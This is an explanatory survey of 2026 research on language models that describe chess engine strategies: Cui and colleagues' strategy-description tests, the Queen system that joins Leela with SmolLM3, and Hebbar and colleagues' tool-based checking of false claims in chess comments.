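A comment can get good ratings without helping anyone play. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) therefore tests whether people can carry out a strategy after reading its description.

Stockfish 16 works out the strategy for a puzzle by building a tree of lines. It chooses the best move at every turn for the player solving the puzzle and keeps up to three of the best replies for the opponent. A language model turns the tree into a few sentences, which the solver, either a language model or a person, can refer to while playing the puzzle.

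At each turn, the program tries up to three opponent replies, records the solver's answer to each, and continues with the reply that the solver handled worst, which may not be the expected one. It then converts Stockfish's score for the final position into a winning chance between 0 and 1. The table shows averages for 100 puzzles with two OpenAI language models as solvers. The stronger one, o3, wrote all the descriptions.

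| What the solver received | o3 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| The board only | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| Names of the relevant concepts | 0.611 | 0.320 |
| A description based on the concepts | 0.648 | 0.475 |
| A description based on the lines | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| The lines themselves | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| Stockfish's own play, for comparison | 0.877 | 0.877 |

Concepts alone helped o3 little. They can work as hints if they indicate what to look for. In Kim and colleagues' study, GPT-4o solved 56% of mate-in-one puzzles without a hint and 74% when told there was a mate. But a concept such as "king safety" doesn't specify a move. The weaker solver gained much more from the concept-based descriptions, partly because o3 had added its own move suggestions to them.

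Cui and colleagues also tested 30 university students on 30 puzzles from a children's book on tactics. Each student solved ten puzzles without help, ten with the book's solution, and ten with a description by o3.

| | Opponent plays the main line | Up to three replies at each turn |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| Description by o3 | 0.604 | 0.513 |
| The book's solution | 0.573 | 0.531 |
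| Best possible score | 0.722 | 0.722 |

On the main line, o3's descriptions raised the students' average by 0.15. When the opponent could choose other replies, the gain fell by about half, to 0.08. The gain from the book's solutions fell less, from 0.12 to 0.09. Cui and colleagues suggest that o3's text captures the main line well but may convey the alternatives less well than the book. The comparison with the book is uncertain, because the two kinds of text differ by only 0.02 to 0.03, while individual students' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.12.

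Access to the correct lines didn't prevent false statements about the board. In one puzzle, o3 correctly told the solver to capture on d5 with the queen, but called the knight there a pawn.

Cui and colleagues consider a description faithful if it preserves the engine's strategy, so that a player can recover its moves. This aim is narrower than explaining why the engine prefers those moves. In position A, a description could tell White to bring the knight to c5 through c3 and a4, and say what to do if the bishop comes out to a6. A student could follow it perfectly without learning that Black's pawns make the bishop bad, and would have nothing to apply in the next game. If the description mentioned the bad bishop, that reason would have come from the language model, because the tree contains only moves and scores.

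ChessBase 27, a commercial chess program, seems to combine an engine and a language model in a similar way. ChessBase's *When Chess Starts to Sing* (2026) describes an assistant that can use the program's other functions. To comment on a game, it takes the variations from the program's existing tactical analysis and explains them in ordinary language. In an example from a later announcement (ChessBase, 2026), a user asks for both sides' plans in a world championship game, and the assistant gives a verdict, an explanation of the pawn structure and a plan for each side. The company says an engine check backs the verdict. Such a check can show that White is better or that a plan fails to a particular reply, but it can't confirm that the pawn structure explains the engine's score.

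### Connecting a language model to Leela's activations

A language model can also work from the engine's activations, without anyone first choosing concepts or lines. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) introduces such a system, Queen, which joins a Leela transformer with 240 million weights to SmolLM3, a general language model with 3 billion.

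Sixteen connecting layers let the language model draw on Leela's tokens for the 64 squares whenever it produces a word. In simplified form, each of them computes

$$h' = h + \tanh(\alpha)\sum_{s} a_s\,U e_s$$

Here h is the language model's list of numbers at the current word, $e_s$ is Leela's token for square s, $a_s$ is the current word's attention weight for that square, and U contains learned weights. The number α starts at zero, so Leela's tokens have no effect on the language model at first and begin to affect it during training. The language model receives no written version of the board, so everything it can report about a particular position has to come through Leela's activations.

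Training has three stages:

1. The connecting layers learn to extract facts about the board, while Leela and the language model stay fixed. A program generates questions such as which pieces stand on a file or attack a square, in the current position or after up to eight further moves. Accuracy on new questions ranges from 96% to almost 100%.
2. The system learns to write explanations from about 8,400 analyses by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger language model.
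3. The system improves on its own explanations in seven rounds. It analyses the positions after three promising moves, and another language model merges these analyses into an explanation of the original position. Stockfish helps to filter out results with illegal or inferior moves, and the system trains on the rest.

Queen's rating rose from 1782 after the second stage to 2697 at the end, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 on Lichess. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201. Each rating comes from 32 games, so its standard error could be as large as 80 or 90 points. The gap between Queen and the general models is several times that.

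Almost all of this skill depends on Leela. Bhaskar and colleagues trained a version without Leela through the second stage, giving it the board as a written list of pieces. It lost all 32 games. In tactical puzzles, it avoided a serious mistake on the first move 9.7% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the version with Leela at the same stage. A version that had Leela but skipped the question training also lost every game, and avoided such a mistake in 1.3% of the puzzles.

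The second failure is more interesting for extracting features. Leela's activations were the same as in the successful version, but the language model could barely use them until it had practised on simple questions. With far more training, the version without Leela might have partly caught up, since the activations only make information from the board easier to extract.

### Why Queen's moves are better than its reasons

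GPT-5.6 Sol also served as a judge and rated the explanations from 1 to 5. It received Stockfish's best lines for comparison.

| | Moves and lines | Use of chess concepts | Fluency | Playing strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 3.51 | 2.76 | 4.45 | 2697 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.51 | 3.61 | 4.99 | 2071 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.55 | 3.30 | 4.98 | 2201 |

GPT-5.6 Sol may have favoured its own text, but Queen also scores well below Gemini for its use of concepts. On the judge's scale, a 3 means an explanation is generally correct but makes serious errors about patterns and themes. In one published example, Queen says a black knight on f8 is still on its starting square, although Black's knights start on b8 and g8. It also credits Black with the bishop pair when White has both bishops too.

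Bhaskar and colleagues describe the gap in playing strength between Queen and Leela as a "verbalization debt", a loss from putting expert knowledge into words. Gaps in Queen's training could explain the low concept score without assuming that Leela represents strategic concepts that language can't easily express. The questions in the first stage cover pieces, moves, attacks and material, but not pawn structure or bad bishops. In the later rounds, Stockfish checks the moves, but nothing checks claims about concepts, such as whether a knight is on an outpost. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that a false statement about a concept can therefore pass from one round's explanations into the next round's training data.

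Further training could help decide between these explanations. Researchers could label positions with the rules from Guid's study and train Queen to identify which bishops are bad and which pawns restrict them. If Queen then described bad bishops correctly in new positions, the main obstacle would have been a lack of relevant training. But this would not prove that Leela represents the concept, because the language model, like a powerful probe, could infer it from the locations of the pieces.

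In another version of Queen, a program wrote the first explanations instead of GPT-5.6 Sol. For each move in a line, the program calculated the changes in Stockfish's handwritten terms and described as many as three of the largest in phrases, for example that a knight now has "more scope". This version started at a rating of 2115, probably helped by lines that Stockfish had checked. After three rounds of improvement it reached 2497, compared with 2346 for the version that started from GPT-5.6 Sol's text. With 32 games each, this difference could easily be chance. Because two very different sources of chess language led to similar strength, a high rating is poor evidence that the stated reasons are right.

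The program's phrases weren't faithful to begin with. Stockfish selected the lines using its neural network's scores, and the handwritten terms only described the result. Even if the bishop had no effect on the network's scores in position A, the program could still have given the bishop's pawns as a reason for the line.

Queen's text also explains Queen's move, which may not be Leela's. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, the two chose different moves 53.8% of the time. Bhaskar and colleagues take this as evidence that Queen doesn't simply copy Leela's policy head and then add a justification. The evidence is weak, because a slightly inaccurate copy would also often choose different moves when several are about equally good.

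A better reason to think that Queen's text could affect its choice is that Queen writes the analysis before it names its move. To test this, we could delete the sentences about the bishop from an analysis of position A, or reverse their meaning, and see whether Queen still chooses the same move.

We could also test whether the text depends on what Leela stores about the bishop by patching c8 in A with the activations from the variant in which the bishop is free. If Queen's text no longer described the bishop as bad, that description would depend on information stored at c8. Otherwise, it might come from the pawns' squares or from a tendency of the language model.

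### Checking a comment piece by piece

A program can easily check many of the statements in a chess comment. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Oh and colleagues, 2026) splits each comment into claims and each claim into parts. A language model, GPT-5.4, then checks the parts with more than 15 tools that report, for example, what a piece attacks or how Stockfish evaluates a position. In one example, a comment praises a queen move to e4 for centralizing the queen, attacking a bishop on b4 and preparing an invasion along the e-file. Only the first part is true, because the queen doesn't attack b4 and a pawn on e5 blocks the file.

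They applied this to comments on 325 moves. For 125 of those moves, they also had lists of the ideas that human experts had mentioned, and they measured how many of these ideas each comment covered. Each model wrote comments with and without access to chess tools.

| Model | False parts, without tools | False parts, with tools | Expert ideas covered, without tools | Expert ideas covered, with tools |
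|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 6.7% | 58.2% | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.6% | 30.1% | 53.2% |

Tools reduced false statements for every model, but their effect on coverage varied. With tools, GPT-5.4 made fewer than half as many errors but covered no more of the experts' ideas. Gemini's coverage fell because it ran out of tool calls and wrote nothing for 25 of the 125 moves. It covered 60.3% of the ideas on the other 100. Choosing the best comment for each position from all the models would have covered 83.1% of the ideas.

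The true error rates are probably higher. Four strong club players examined 50 of the claims. They agreed with 83–94% of GPT-5.4's "wrong" verdicts but only 14–57% of its "correct" ones. The second range is based on just 15 claims, and a player who called a claim "mostly correct" was counted as disagreeing.

A language model without such tools is a much worse judge. Kim and colleagues had proposed having a language model score comments automatically with the help of an engine's evaluation. When Hebbar and colleagues applied this method to 451 comments in which at least half of the parts were false, a third still got at least 4 out of 5 for relevance. Of the mostly false comments that GPT-5.4 wrote without tools, 96.9% got such a rating, the same share as for all its comments. A newer model with access to Stockfish's lines judged Queen's explanations, but its ratings should be treated with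 similar caution.

The error rates exclude purely strategic claims because the tools can't settle them. In position A, a program can use these tools to confirm that no black pawn can attack a knight on c5 and that the bishop can't reach that square, but not that the bishop is bad or that the knight therefore belongs on c5. Guid's rules could serve as an additional, imperfect check on whether the bishop is bad.

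A comment can contain no false statements and still be unfaithful to the engine. Measuring coverage of expert ideas doesn't solve this, because it compares the comment with what people said about the move. If an engine preferred a move for a reason the experts missed, an accurate account of that reason would earn no coverage credit, and a familiar but irrelevant explanation could score higher.
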